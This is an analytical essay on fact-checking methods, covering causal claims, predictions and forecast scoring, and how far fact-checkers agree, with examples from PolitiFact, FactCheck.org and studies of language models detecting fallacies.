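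"Gross mismanagement" is an interpretation. Nichols could check who managed the forests, and he found that the state owned 2% of California's forest land and the federal government more than 60%, so much of any blame would fall on Trump's own administration. Whether the management was bad enough to call "gross" is a judgement that neither organisation rated. Nichols also had to interpret the tweet, because it didn't mention the state government. He took Trump to be suggesting that the state controlled the forests. That is a natural reading of a threat to stop federal payments, but part of the fact-check depends on it. His source for the ownership figures, Keith Gilless, was a Berkeley professor who also chaired the state's forestry board, so he had an interest in the question of blame, although anyone can confirm the figures elsewhere.

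The threat was neither true nor false when Trump made it, and PolitiFact mentioned it without rating it. A checker could find out later whether he carried it out. Within days he approved California's request for a major disaster declaration. In 2020 a Facebook post claimed that he had denied the state fire aid. *Yes, Trump Said He Offered Russia Help With Wildfires* (Nichols, 2020) rated the post False but noted that Trump had repeatedly threatened to withhold aid.

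### Why a cause is harder to check than a number

Officials can count how many buildings a fire destroyed. To find out how many it destroyed because of poor forest management, somebody has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise:

effect = what happened − what would have happened without the cause

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the supposed cause. Trump's tweet about the California fires was easy to refute because it left no room for any other cause. He later tweeted that with proper forest management the fires "would never happen", and PolitiFact rated that False too. If he had said that better management would have saved a thousand homes, a checker would have needed an estimate of how many homes would have burned in better-managed forests.

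To estimate the missing term, researchers can run a randomised trial. They assign people by chance to receive a treatment or not, so the untreated group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without it. In *Fact-checking is not enough*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd argues that before claiming one thing caused another, researchers should measure every variable that might matter, assign people to conditions at random, include a control group, make enough observations, report everything and submit the work to peer review. Nobody can randomly assign people to tax brackets or federal laws, so he concludes that many political claims about causes are indefensible.

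That standard is too strict. Economists can compare similar places where only one changed its policy, and fire scientists don't need a trial to know how wind carries embers. But these methods depend on assumptions, so experts who make different ones can reach different answers from the same data.

In February 2026 Abigail Spanberger, the governor of Virginia, said Trump's tariffs had forced American families to pay more than $1,700 each. No agency records this figure, because it is the difference between what families paid and what they would have paid without the tariffs. A claim-detection program would probably still treat it as a statistic. PolitiFact (2026) traced it to a study that put the average cost at $1,745 from February 2025 to January 2026, then compared it with four estimates from three other groups. Three were roughly the same or within $350, and one was lower. PolitiFact rated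 the claim Mostly True.

In March, Gigafact (2026), a network of US newsrooms that publishes short fact-checks, listed three estimates of the annual cost per household: $1,000 from the Tax Foundation, $1,751 from Yale's Budget Lab, and $2,048 from the National Taxpayers Union, which had averaged other estimates. By the lowest figure, Spanberger overstated the cost by 70%. Gigafact also cites the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's finding that US consumers and firms bore about 90% of the burden. Dividing that share between households and firms requires another estimate, which may explain part of the spread. Comparing independent estimates is a sensible way to check a claim like Spanberger's, but it shows only that her figure was within the range of informed estimates.

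Claims about the whole economy are even harder to check. Trump wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tariffs had "created an American economic miracle". Associated Press reporters, in a fact-check carried by Fortune (2026), took this as a claim that tariffs had ignited growth, and concluded that the proof he offered was "often off-base or wrong altogether". Official figures can show whether growth sped up, but not what it would have been without the tariffs. The reporters' conclusion is about Trump's evidence, so it doesn't establish whether the claim itself is true.

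### False, unsupported and oversimplified

Fact-checkers can reach at least three findings on a causal claim, and their ratings often don't clearly distinguish them. A claim is *false* if the evidence shows it is wrong. It is *unsupported* if neither the speaker nor the checker has good enough evidence for it, though it may still be true. It is *oversimplified* if the speaker names a real factor but ignores others that matter.

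All three could apply to claims about California's forests, depending on the wording. "Poor management was the only reason for the fires" is false. "More thinning would have saved Paradise" is unsupported. Dicus thought only that thinning might have slowed the fire, and other experts doubted even that. "California burns because nobody thins its forests" is oversimplified, because thinning reduces fire risk in some of the state's conifer forests but is irrelevant or harmful in chaparral.

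Nichols wrote that PolitiFact rated Trump's "oversimplified claim False". The rating was fair because the tweet excluded every cause except poor management, but it would have been harsh if the tweet had only called poor management a major cause. The Daily Herald's *Facts Matter*, summarising a *New York Times* check of the same tweet, had "misleading" in its headline and "false information" in its first sentence. None of PolitiFact's six ratings is for unsupported claims, whereas Check Your Fact can rate a claim Unsubstantiated.

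When a fact-checker reports "no evidence" for a claim, how much that counts against the claim depends on whether a search would have found evidence if the claim were true. If someone says a stadium collapsed yesterday and no one has reported it, the claim is almost certainly false, because a collapse would have made the news. If someone says a new supplement prevents colds and nobody has tested it, the lack of evidence is very weak evidence against the claim. A reader who sees only "no evidence" can't tell which of these the checker means.

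### The complaint that checkers present judgement as fact

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, attacks verdicts of this kind in *When Fact Checkers Stop Checking Facts* (2025). One target is a FactCheck.org headline from August 2025, "No Evidence for Trump's Claims of 'Rigged' or 'Phony' Job Numbers". The article argues that nobody can prove there is no evidence, because nobody can search all the information in existence. It also objects to verdicts that rely on experts. FactCheck.org had called Trump's justification for higher tariffs on European goods misleading. By AEI's count, the support for that verdict was one economist's remark and some references to unnamed experts.

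Its third complaint is about causes. PolitiFact rated Trump's claim "I've stopped six wars" Mostly False. AEI argues that without "an objective and definitive counterfactual", the rating is only a difference of opinion about the evidence. The article recommends that fact-checkers keep to claims they can test objectively, admit when they can't test something, and stop treating one side's experts as the last word.

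PolitiFact and FactCheck.org put the burden of proof on the speaker. When they say there is "no evidence" for a claim, they mean that the speaker supplied no good evidence and the checkers found none. This rule is reasonable, though a headline can still leave readers thinking that the claim has been disproved.

Fact-checkers have a mixed record on using experts. If AEI describes the tariff article accurately, the article was thinly sourced. But in the wildfire article, FactCheck.org named its experts and reported where Dicus disagreed with Newman, so readers could see how much of the conclusion was in dispute.

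AEI's demand for a definitive counterfactual goes too far, because no causal claim has one. If fact-checkers accepted it, a politician could avoid scrutiny by claiming to have caused something instead of citing a figure. Scholars disagree about whether causal claims can be checked at all. But a checker can still look up facts about the six wars, such as whether all six were wars, whether the fighting stopped, and whether American officials took part in the talks.

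### Checking the step from facts to conclusion

Byrd wants fact-checkers to do more, because people can agree on all the facts and still draw conclusions that don't follow from them. He calls for "argument-checking", which means publicising the reasoning errors of public figures, as the organisation Clearer Thinking did in videos about the 2016 US primary debates. He also cites research suggesting that people spot errors in others' reasoning more easily than in their own, which is a reason to have outsiders do the job. He does not show that argument-checkers would agree with each other.

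Argumentation theorists have already worked out many of the questions that someone checking an argument would ask. According to *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the decisions of AI agents, the philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued about sixty common patterns of argument, each with *critical questions* that probe where it tends to fail. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), an entry in a competition to generate such questions automatically, describes their purpose as "unmasking the assumptions held by the premises of the argument".

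The invented minister implied that a tax cut had lowered unemployment. Critical questions would include whether unemployment was already falling before the cut, whether it also fell in similar countries that left taxes alone, and whether something else, such as lower interest rates, could explain the fall. The checker could largely answer the first two from official statistics, then publish the answers and let readers see how strong the inference is, without giving a verdict on the tax cut's effect.

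Language models can draft questions like these, but someone still has to answer them. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) presents a dataset of about 5,000 hand-labelled questions and tests 11 models on writing their own.

### Reconstructing the faulty step

Other researchers have tried to get software to state the bad inference itself. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, started from health claims that cite a real study and misrepresent it. They treated each claim as the conclusion of an argument with a missing step:

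accurate premise + faulty premise ⇒ false claim

One of their examples is the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The cited study found that a related drug, chloroquine, reduced infection with a coronavirus, but it used cells in a dish and the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak. Drawing the claim from this study requires assuming that what works in cells works in people, that the two viruses behave alike, and that the two drugs do too. All three assumptions can be unjustified even if every fact about the study is correct.

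Three annotators reconstructed 184 such arguments from articles by HealthFeedback, a fact-checking site that works with scientists. They identified 435 faulty steps and sorted them into nine types of fallacy. They agreed moderately on the types, with an alpha of 0.52, about as much as Full Fact's volunteers agreed on whether a sentence was a claim. On average, an annotator working alone found 72.5% of the faulty steps in the final version of an argument. People seem to find it hard to name errors in reasoning consistently, even when a published article has already explained them.

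GPT-4 named at least one correct fallacy in 57% of the arguments, compared with 26% for random guessing. The task was easier than real fact-checking because the annotators had already taken the relevant facts about each study from HealthFeedback's articles and restated them in plain language.

In a follow-up, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024), the same team removed that help and gave the models passages from the studies themselves. Programs trained for scientific fact-checking, which had been right 82% to 91% of the time on their usual tests, judged 37% to 56% of the false claims to be supported. Language models also accepted more of the false claims after reading the passages. GPT-4 called 4% of them true from memory and 27% with the passages. For Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, the figure rose from 8% to 44%.

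In a preliminary test, the researchers asked models which fallacies a claim involved. The models found fallacies in 85% to 99% of the false claims but also in 78% to 99% of the true ones, which is too many for the results to be useful to a fact-checker.

More recent work has addressed parts of the problem. Poliakov and Shvai (2025), in *MisSynth*, trained models on artificial examples of fallacies and raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B by more than 35 percentage points. But they gave the model the faulty premise and asked it only to name the type of fallacy, so it did not have to find the error.

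*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) presents rules for comparing the causal links in a claim with those in the evidence. A program labels each link as causing, preventing, enabling or intending. If a claim says that exercise causes muscle fatigue and the evidence says that exercise prevents it, the rules point to a contradiction. The program's explanation is easy to follow, but it assumes that the evidence's causal statements are true. The program can detect that a politician has contradicted a report, but not whether the report's causal claim is well supported.

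Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, revisited 84 of the false health claims with newer models and compared the models' reasoning with HealthFeedback's. Given detailed instructions and the full text of the study each claim misused, GPT-5 called 75% of the claims incorrect, Qwen3-32B 73% and Claude Opus 4.7 45%. Without the study, they called 85%, 82% and 77% incorrect. The models may have remembered published fact-checks of these claims, but reading the study still seems to have made them more likely to accept a misuse of it.

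The models often reached the correct verdict through different reasoning from the expert's. GPT-5 followed the expert's reasoning on 32% of the claims, Qwen3-32B on 15.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 8%. Much of the other reasoning was still sound. Ghafoor and colleagues found that between 80% and 87% of the reasoning either matched the expert's or was faithful to the study, relevant and sufficient for the verdict.

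Those pass rates are probably too high. The same three models that produced the reasoning also judged its relevance and sufficiency, and one researcher, who knew which model had written what, did the manual checks alone. The test also contained no true claims, so a model that answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 100% on verdicts.

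## What do fact-checkers do with predictions?

Haas reported that fact-checkers say they don't check predictions. But politicians ask for votes based on forecasts, and fact-checkers often publish findings on them anyway. Fact-checkers can skip a forecast, check the present facts it rests on, check whether the quoted forecaster made it, compare it with official or expert forecasts, or wait and rate it once the outcome is known.

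### Skipping the forecast, or checking the facts under it

Fact-checkers don't publish lists of the statements they pass over, so skipped forecasts are hard to find, but one appears in a fact-check of another claim. In an October 2008 debate, Barack Obama, then a candidate, said that under his health care proposal people could keep a plan they liked, and that he would help lower their premiums. Holan (2008), in *Obama’s plan expands existing system*, rated the part about keeping plans True but set aside the savings, writing that it "remains to be seen" whether the proposal would achieve them. The *Forbes* columnist Avik Roy quotes this passage in *PolitiFact Tries To Hide That It Rated 'Keep Your Health Plan' Promise*.

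Three weeks later PolitiFact did rate a savings forecast. An Obama campaign ad promised that the same proposal would cut the typical family's health costs by $2,500 a year, and Holan (2008), in *Savings projection is best case scenario*, rated that Half True. The dollar figure may have made the forecast look more like a fact, but evidence about the outcome was just as far in the future.

A checker can work on present facts instead, as FactCheck.org did with Donald Trump's remarks about Ford in the first presidential debate of 2016. Trump said that Ford was moving its small-car division abroad and that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Ford had confirmed that it would move small-car production to Mexico over the next two to three years, so any job losses were mostly still to come. In *FactChecking the First Debate* (2016), FactCheck.org looked at commitments Ford had already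 made. Ford's contract with the car workers' union included $9 billion of investment in US plants and a commitment to create or retain more than 8,500 jobs. Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, told CNN that no jobs would be lost.

FactCheck.org concluded that Trump was wrong about the jobs. The investment plans support that conclusion, but Fields's assurance was itself a prediction, and he had an obvious interest in making it. The *Detroit Free Press*, which FactCheck.org also quoted, was more careful and expected the effect on US jobs to be minimal "in the near-term".

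### Clinton's 3.5 million jobs

In the same debate, Hillary Clinton said that "independent experts" expected Trump's tax plan to eliminate 3.5 million jobs and her own plans to create 10 million. She also said that his plan might bring another recession. The CheckThat! data marks the jobs claim as check-worthy. The claim is a conditional forecast, a statement of what will happen if something else happens first, and nobody could know on the night of the debate whether it would come true.

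Fact-checkers therefore checked who had made the prediction. CNN's *Fact check presidential debate* (2016) traced the numbers to a report by Mark Zandi, chief economist at the research firm Moody's Analytics. The report predicted a loss of 3.4 million jobs under Trump. AP pointed out that Clinton's "experts" were Zandi alone, and that he had donated to her campaign.

FactCheck.org compared her words with Moody's report and found larger problems. The 3.4 million figure was based on Trump enacting all his proposed policies, not only his tax plan. Moody's expected Congress to resist many of them, and its "most-likely scenario" for a Trump presidency was less dire. Trump had also published a new plan with much smaller tax cuts since the report came out, and Zandi said he could not tell how the new plan would affect the economy without more detail from the campaign.

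Clinton's figure of 10 million jobs was misleading in a different way. Moody's forecast 10.4 million new jobs if she carried out all her plans, but it expected about 7.2 million of them under existing law.

A voter who read all this would learn that Clinton had quoted an outdated worst case as if it were the expected result, but not whether Moody's was good at forecasting employment. FactCheck.org reported Zandi's donation, a possible sign of bias, but not how his earlier forecasts had turned out, which would have been more direct evidence of whether to believe him.

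### "If you like your health care plan, you can keep it"

Obama went on repeating his promise about health plans as president, and PolitiFact returned to it for five years. Its findings follow.

| Date | Statement | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | Under Obama's proposal, people can keep a plan they like | True |
| August 2009 | The same promise, with bills before Congress | Half True |
| June 2012 | The same promise, with the Affordable Care Act in law | Half True |
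| October 2013 | Valerie Jarrett, an Obama adviser: nothing in the law forces people out of their plans | False |
| November 2013 | Obama: what he had said was that people could keep a plan "if it hasn’t changed since the law passed" | Pants on Fire |
| December 2013 | The original promise | Lie of the Year |

PolitiFact judges a statement by what was known at the time, which explains some of the changes in its ratings of Obama's promise that people could keep their health insurance. In 2008 Congress had no bill for a checker to read. Holan (2009), in *Barack Obama promises you can keep your health insurance*, explained that PolitiFact "finally" had detailed bills to examine, and lowered the rating. She later defended the 2008 rating on Twitter, according to the Washington Examiner's *PolitiFact editor defends rating Obama health insurance promise as 'true'*. She wrote that the campaign proposal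 did not require people to buy insurance, and so involved a "very different set of facts". The rule is also consistent with PolitiFact's decision not to change its 2009 and 2012 ratings when conservatives complained about them in 2013.

The 2012 rating is harder to defend. By then the administration's "grandfathering" rules let insurers keep selling an existing plan only if they changed it very little. Holan (2013) notes in *Lie of the Year* that the health secretary had acknowledged in June 2010 that some plans would disappear. In March 2012 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of legislation for Congress, had also projected that the law would cause four million people to lose their employer's coverage by 2016. Louis Jacobson, who wrote PolitiFact's 2012 fact-check, cited that projection but still rated the promise Half True. He reasoned that the law "does take pains"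 to let people keep their plans (quoted in Daily Kos, *You can keep your health insurance*, 2013).

Between that rating and the Lie of the Year, insurers sent out about four million cancellation letters, but neither the promise nor the law's main provisions changed. Roy, on the right, argued that the promise had been impossible to keep since 2008, because Obama's campaign plan already required insurers to accept all comers and to charge the sick and the healthy the same. *The most interesting reactions to the 2013 Lie of the Year* (Holan and Bowers, 2013) reports that Joan McCarter of Daily Kos, on the left, asked what had changed in a year besides a media frenzy. PolitiFact's choice of a Lie of the Year is not a rating on its scale, and Holan's article relies partly on what officials knew in 2010. But if that knowledge was enough to make the promise a lie when Obama repeated it in 2012,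 Half True was too generous then.

Another problem, which nobody could see at the time, was that PolitiFact compared the promise with an official forecast that was mostly about a different group from the one that got the cancellation letters. The Congressional Budget Office's projection concerned people with insurance through an employer. According to Jacobson (2013), in *Barack Obama says that what he'd said was you could keep your plan*, the letters were common only among people who bought their own insurance, about 5% of Americans.

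Some of the disagreement is about whether Obama's sentence described his proposal, forecast what insurers would do, or guaranteed something to each listener. Holan's 2008 article found that his "description of his plan is accurate". The Washington Examiner's *Politifact's pants are on fire on coverage of Obamacare promises* mocked this as asking only "Did he really promise this?" The sentence was false as a guarantee to everyone, but it was fairly accurate as a forecast for a typical insured person, since fewer than 2% of the 262 million people with insurance got a letter.

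PolitiFact gave its harshest rating, Pants on Fire, to the claim in the table that was easiest to check, Obama's reworded version of his promise. It was about what he had said in the past, and PolitiFact counted 37 times he had made the promise without the added caveat.

Roy argues more broadly that a fact is something that has already happened, so PolitiFact was doing "prediction-checking", a job he would leave to think tanks with expertise in the subject. He is right that checking facts and checking predictions need different evidence. But a reporter in 2009 could have shown that the promise had exceptions without predicting anything, just by reading what a bill would allow insurers to change.

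### Waiting to see

PolitiFact tracked more than 500 of Obama's campaign promises on a separate meter. Halfway through his first term, it rated 133 as kept and 33 as broken. By December 2012, it rated 218 as kept and 113 as broken (PolitiFact, 2012). The number of broken promises more than tripled in under two years, probably in part because a president can say he is still working on a promise until his term begins to run out.

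Many of these promises are about the politician's own conduct, so they are fairly easy to check. Obama promised to appoint a special adviser on violence against women and did. He also promised to work out his health care plan in meetings televised on C-SPAN, the public affairs network, but most of the work was done in private. Adair, in *Promises promises*, rated that promise broken.

PolitiFact says it rates promises on "verifiable outcomes, not on intentions or effort". In *PolitiFact’s “Trump-O-Meter” is an embarrassing encapsulation of the problem with modern media*, written for the progressive watchdog Media Matters, Molloy (2020) argues that PolitiFact applies this rule inconsistently. Trump had said, "we’re going to be saying Merry Christmas at every store". Shops went on saying "Happy Holidays", but PolitiFact rated the promise kept because Trump himself avoided the phrase. Obama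 had promised to put the "full weight" of his administration behind a bill against workplace discrimination. He supported two versions, but neither became law, and PolitiFact rated the promise broken.

Molloy's criticism is stronger in the Obama case, because Obama had promised effort and PolitiFact scored him on an outcome he hadn't promised. It is less persuasive on Social Security. Trump pledged not to cut the program and then tried several times to do so, but Congress stopped him, and PolitiFact rated the promise kept because nobody's benefits had fallen. That rating follows the rule exactly, but it also shows the rule's weakness, since a politician can get credit for an outcome he tried to prevent.

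### Scoring forecasts by their results

People who study forecasting also wait for the outcome, but they require a forecast to have a stated probability, a date, and a rule for settling the question (its "resolution criteria") in advance. In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement with the US securities regulator, to launch a public sale of shares, before 15 March 2026. The question specifies a document, an agency and a deadline, so two people who disagree about OpenAI's prospects should still agree afterwards on whether it filed in time.

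The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who said 95% scores 0.0025 if it happens and 0.9025 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

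Suppose two forecasters each make predictions about the same ten events, one always saying 70% and the other always saying 95%. If seven events happen, their average scores are:

- 70% forecaster: (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21
- 95% forecaster: (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.27

The 95% forecaster has done worse than someone who said 50% throughout, because three confident misses cost far more than seven confident hits gained. The result depends on how many events happen:

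| Events that happen, out of ten | Always says 70% | Always says 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.003 |
| 9 | 0.130 | 0.093 |
| 8 | 0.170 | 0.183 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.273 |

A single outcome is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, so the 70% forecaster is right. On one event, the overconfident forecaster will get the better score 70% of the time. Over ten unrelated events, that chance falls to about 15%, and over fifty, to about 2%. For the same reason, a fact-checker who waits to see whether a politician's single forecast came true learns very little about whether it was reasonable, unless the politician claimed to be certain.

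### Forecasts with an "if"

Another problem with Clinton's forecast is that Congress never enacted the full set of policies behind the 3.4 million figure. Trump won the election, but the tax law he signed in 2017 was not the plan in Zandi's report. The outcome o therefore doesn't exist, and there is nothing to subtract from p. On prediction markets, where people bet on events, the organisers have to refund the bets if a question's condition never comes true (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

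Even when the condition holds, the score may not test what the speaker meant. Alexander gives the example of forecasting whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. They might win because the economy is already bad, so a forecaster could correctly predict a bad economy that the Democrats did not cause. Politicians nearly always mean their conditional forecasts causally. Clinton was claiming that Trump's plan would destroy jobs, not just that jobs would be disappearing at the time.

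Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are trying to avoid this problem by using *Freeciv*, a strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again to see what happens with and without the change, which fact-checkers can't do with an election.

### Scoring hundreds of forecasts at once

Metaculus scores forecasts on a large scale by running tournaments between AI forecasting programs, or bots, and its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots gave probabilities on 297 scored questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of those questions, with their forecasts hidden so that the bots couldn't copy them. Metaculus combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median, and compared the teams only on questions that it hadn't annulled or had trouble settling.

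The latest results are in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Metaculus uses its own scoring rule instead of the Brier score, and a head-to-head score of zero means the teams did equally well. The Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros had won by 20.03 points. Individual Pros still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together.

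The spring results also show why one question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average gap was only 1.25 points.

This makes one of the fact-checkers' existing methods more useful. When they compare a politician's forecast with an expert's, they could choose forecasters whose past accuracy is on record, including AI systems, which can now produce a forecast on the day the politician speaks. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already does something similar for political questions. It publishes probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and AI systems, along with the AI systems' reasoning and a record of which questions have been settled or annulled.

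AI systems are weaker at forecasting conditional questions, which matter a great deal in politics. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

### Which political predictions could be scored

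Many predictions could be checked if someone wrote the question carefully. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives two examples from a Metaculus contest: who would win Nepal's elections and whether the US would attack Iran. The next table applies the same test to politicians' statements.

| Prediction | Could it be scored? |
|---|---|
| Obama: double American exports between 2012 and 2016 | Yes, given a probability; official figures would settle it |
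| Obama: save the typical family $2,500 a year | Only with a date, a definition of "typical" and a baseline to measure savings from |
| Obama: people can keep a health plan they like | Only with a threshold for how many people may lose one |
| Clinton: Trump's tax plan would cost 3.5 million jobs | No, because the plan never took effect |
| Perot: a trade deal would make "a giant sucking sound" of departing jobs | No; it has no number and no date |
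| Obama: an agenda that "works for the American people" | No; people would disagree about whether it had happened |

Politicians rarely give probabilities. A checker could treat an unqualified prediction as a forecast of 100%, which would get the worst possible score, 1, if it failed, but speakers often don't mean to be taken that literally. In Clinton's "maybe have another recession", "maybe" could mean almost any probability, so no outcome would count against the prediction.

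Turning a slogan into a question with a clear answer also takes judgement. The four million cancellation letters went to about 1.5% of insured Americans. If a checker in 2009 had rewritten Obama's promise as "fewer than 2% of insured people will lose their plan", the prediction would have come true, but with a threshold of 1% it would have failed.

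## Do fact-checkers agree with one another, and does agreement justify the line they draw?

Two fact-checkers who rewrote Obama's promise as a testable claim could pick different thresholds and reach opposite verdicts. Defenders of fact-checking answer such worries by saying that fact-checkers usually agree. Researchers have measured how often people agree that a statement can be checked, how often organisations choose the same statements, and how often they reach the same verdict. Their results range from almost no agreement to almost complete agreement.

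### Recognising a checkable statement

Members of the public are fairly good at telling which statements are checkable. Merpert, Furman and colleagues (2017), in *Is That Even Checkable?*, gave 3,357 people an extract from an invented political speech and asked which of its eight statements contained checkable facts. The average score was 69%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A short training session raised scores. Young people, men, graduates and people who worked with data did better. Political affiliation slightly lowered people's scores when the statements came from named politicians.

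Two of the researchers worked for Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, and answers counted as correct if they matched the researchers' own. The experiment therefore shows how well people can apply the fact-checkers' rule, and that they can learn to apply it better, but not whether the rule is good.

Specialists disagree too. In *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, Nieminen and Sankari (2021) assessed a random sample of 858 PolitiFact articles from 2007 to 2019 against 24 criteria. Fifteen of these describe types of statement they consider uncheckable, including claims about the future, vague claims, opinions, value judgements and reports of personal experience. One researcher read every article, and the other independently read a fifth.

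The two researchers agreed well on whether a claim was about the future, with an alpha of 0.83, but only moderately on whether it was too vague, at 0.53. Alpha was about zero for opinions and value judgements, but this is weak evidence of disagreement because such claims were rare in the sample. The zero for value judgements came from a single article, which one researcher counted as a value judgement and the other as an opinion. Alpha was 0.70 for whether a claim was checkable, regardless of the reason.

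Full Fact's volunteers reached an agreement score of only 0.46, but they had seven categories to choose from, and Nieminen and Sankari had already used their criteria together in earlier studies. The rule about the future was one of the easiest to apply consistently, probably because it requires checking only what period the claim covers. That may be part of its appeal to fact-checkers, but it doesn't show that evidence has no bearing on forecasts.

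Nieminen and Sankari counted 92 articles, or 11% of their sample, in which PolitiFact had rated an uncheckable claim. They looked only at claims PolitiFact had chosen to check, so they could not count the checkable claims it had skipped.

### Choosing the same claims

News organisations rarely choose the same sentences from a debate. Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues (2019), in *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates*, compared what nine of them checked in the four general-election debates of 2016. Of the 5,415 sentences in the transcripts, 880 were picked by at least one organisation, 492 by only one, and just one by all nine. The organisations also differed in how much they checked, with NPR, the US public radio network, picking 371 sentences and the Washington Post 95.

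Some overlap would occur by chance. The next table gives two estimates of how much there would be if each organisation had picked the same number of sentences at random. The first draws from the whole transcript, and the second from only about 1,300 sentences, which assumes that 24% of the transcript was check-worthy, the share in ClaimBuster's debates.

| Sentences picked by | Actual number | Random choice from all 5,415 | Random choice from 1,300 |
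|---|---|---|---|
| At least one organisation | 880 | about 1,460 | about 980 |
| At least two | 388 | about 190 | about 490 |
| At least three | 197 | about 15 | about 160 |

The nine organisations' choices overlapped far more than if each had picked sentences at random from the whole transcript, as expected, since none of them checks sentences like "thank you". But the overlap was close to what they would have got by picking at random from only the check-worthy sentences. This comparison is rough because it assumes that 24% of sentences were check-worthy, and the true share in these debates may be different. Still, it suggests that the organisations broadly agreed on which sentences contained claims, but agreed much less on which claims mattered most.

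Gencheva and colleagues say overlap was low because each organisation followed its own editorial line and none tried to be exhaustive. An organisation might skip a sentence because it seemed true or dull, or because staff ran out of time. Low overlap is therefore poor evidence that organisations disagree about what can be checked.

The overlap between the Washington Post's Fact Checker and PolitiFact has depended heavily on their editorial aims. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared their work on the 2016 presidential candidates and found that both had checked only one statement in ten. The overlap was far greater during Trump's presidency. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that the Post's records included 77% of a set of 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse. The overlap rose because the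 Post had largely stopped selecting statements and was trying to log every false or misleading one Trump made, in a database that held 30,573 of them.

Organisations that continued to choose which statements to check overlapped less. In a random sample of 100 statements by Trump that PolitiFact had checked, FactCheck.org had checked 21 and Snopes, a US site that investigates rumours, had checked eight.

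### Giving the same verdict

When two organisations check the same statement, they usually agree about whether it is broadly true or false, but they often disagree about how false it is. Lim found that the Post and PolitiFact agreed fairly often on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, and much less often on statements in the range of Half True and Mostly False.

Her early draft reported a more alarming result, that 14 of 70 shared statements had received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter (2017) explained that Lim had split each scale into two halves, with Half True and Two Pinocchios on the truthful side and Mostly False and Three Pinocchios on the other. A statement rated Half True by PolitiFact and Three Pinocchios by the Post therefore counted as a complete contradiction, although those ratings are adjacent. No statement that one organisation rated fully true had received either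 of the two lowest ratings from the other.

Markowitz and colleagues also found weak agreement in the middle of the scale. Across 109 of Trump's statements, the correlation between the Post's Pinocchios and PolitiFact's ratings was 0.45, where 1 would mean that the two scales rose and fell exactly together. The organisations agreed almost perfectly on statements PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but statements it rated Half True got an apparently random number of Pinocchios. For example, Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection got four Pinocchios, the worst rating, but PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

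The researchers also report near-complete agreement on whether statements were true or false, but their main comparison could hardly have found disagreement. The Post's database contains no statements the Post judged true. If PolitiFact called a statement false and the Post found it accurate, the statement would be missing from the database and would count as one the Post had not checked. The small comparison with Snopes and FactCheck.org found no contradictions, and it is better evidence because those sites publish some statements they judged true.

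The largest comparison produced the most striking figure. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, collected 22,349 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact had published between 2016 and August 2022. A program found 749 claims that both seemed to have checked, and the researchers concluded that only one pair of verdicts truly conflicted. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict:

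| What counts as disagreement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference in rating | 228 of 749 | 30% |
| Any difference after merging True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False | 193 of 749 | 26% |
| Differences in focus, timing or interpretation, leaving out pairs that were not really the same claim | 73 of 692 | 11% |
| Only a direct contradiction | 1 of 749 | 0.1% |

Lee and colleagues read all 228 pairs with different ratings to find out why the ratings differed. In 98 pairs, they differed because Snopes has extra ratings, such as Miscaptioned and Satire. In 57, the program had matched claims that were similar but not the same, such as "five people died" in the US Capitol riot of January 2021 and "only one person died".

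Other cases look more like real disagreement. In 59, the two organisations had focused on different things. For example, both found that members of Congress had not raised their own salaries by 21%, but Snopes rated the claim False and PolitiFact rated it Mostly False, because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. In 13 cases, Snopes found a claim unproven and PolitiFact found it false. These include a rumour that the rapper DMX had been vaccinated against COVID-19 shortly before his heart attack. The researchers put these cases down to timing, since evidence can emerge between one article and the next. The one contradiction was over whether the politician Ben Carson had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. He had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should. Snopes took this to mean immigrants and PolitiFact any American, so they disagreed about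 what he meant, not about the evidence.

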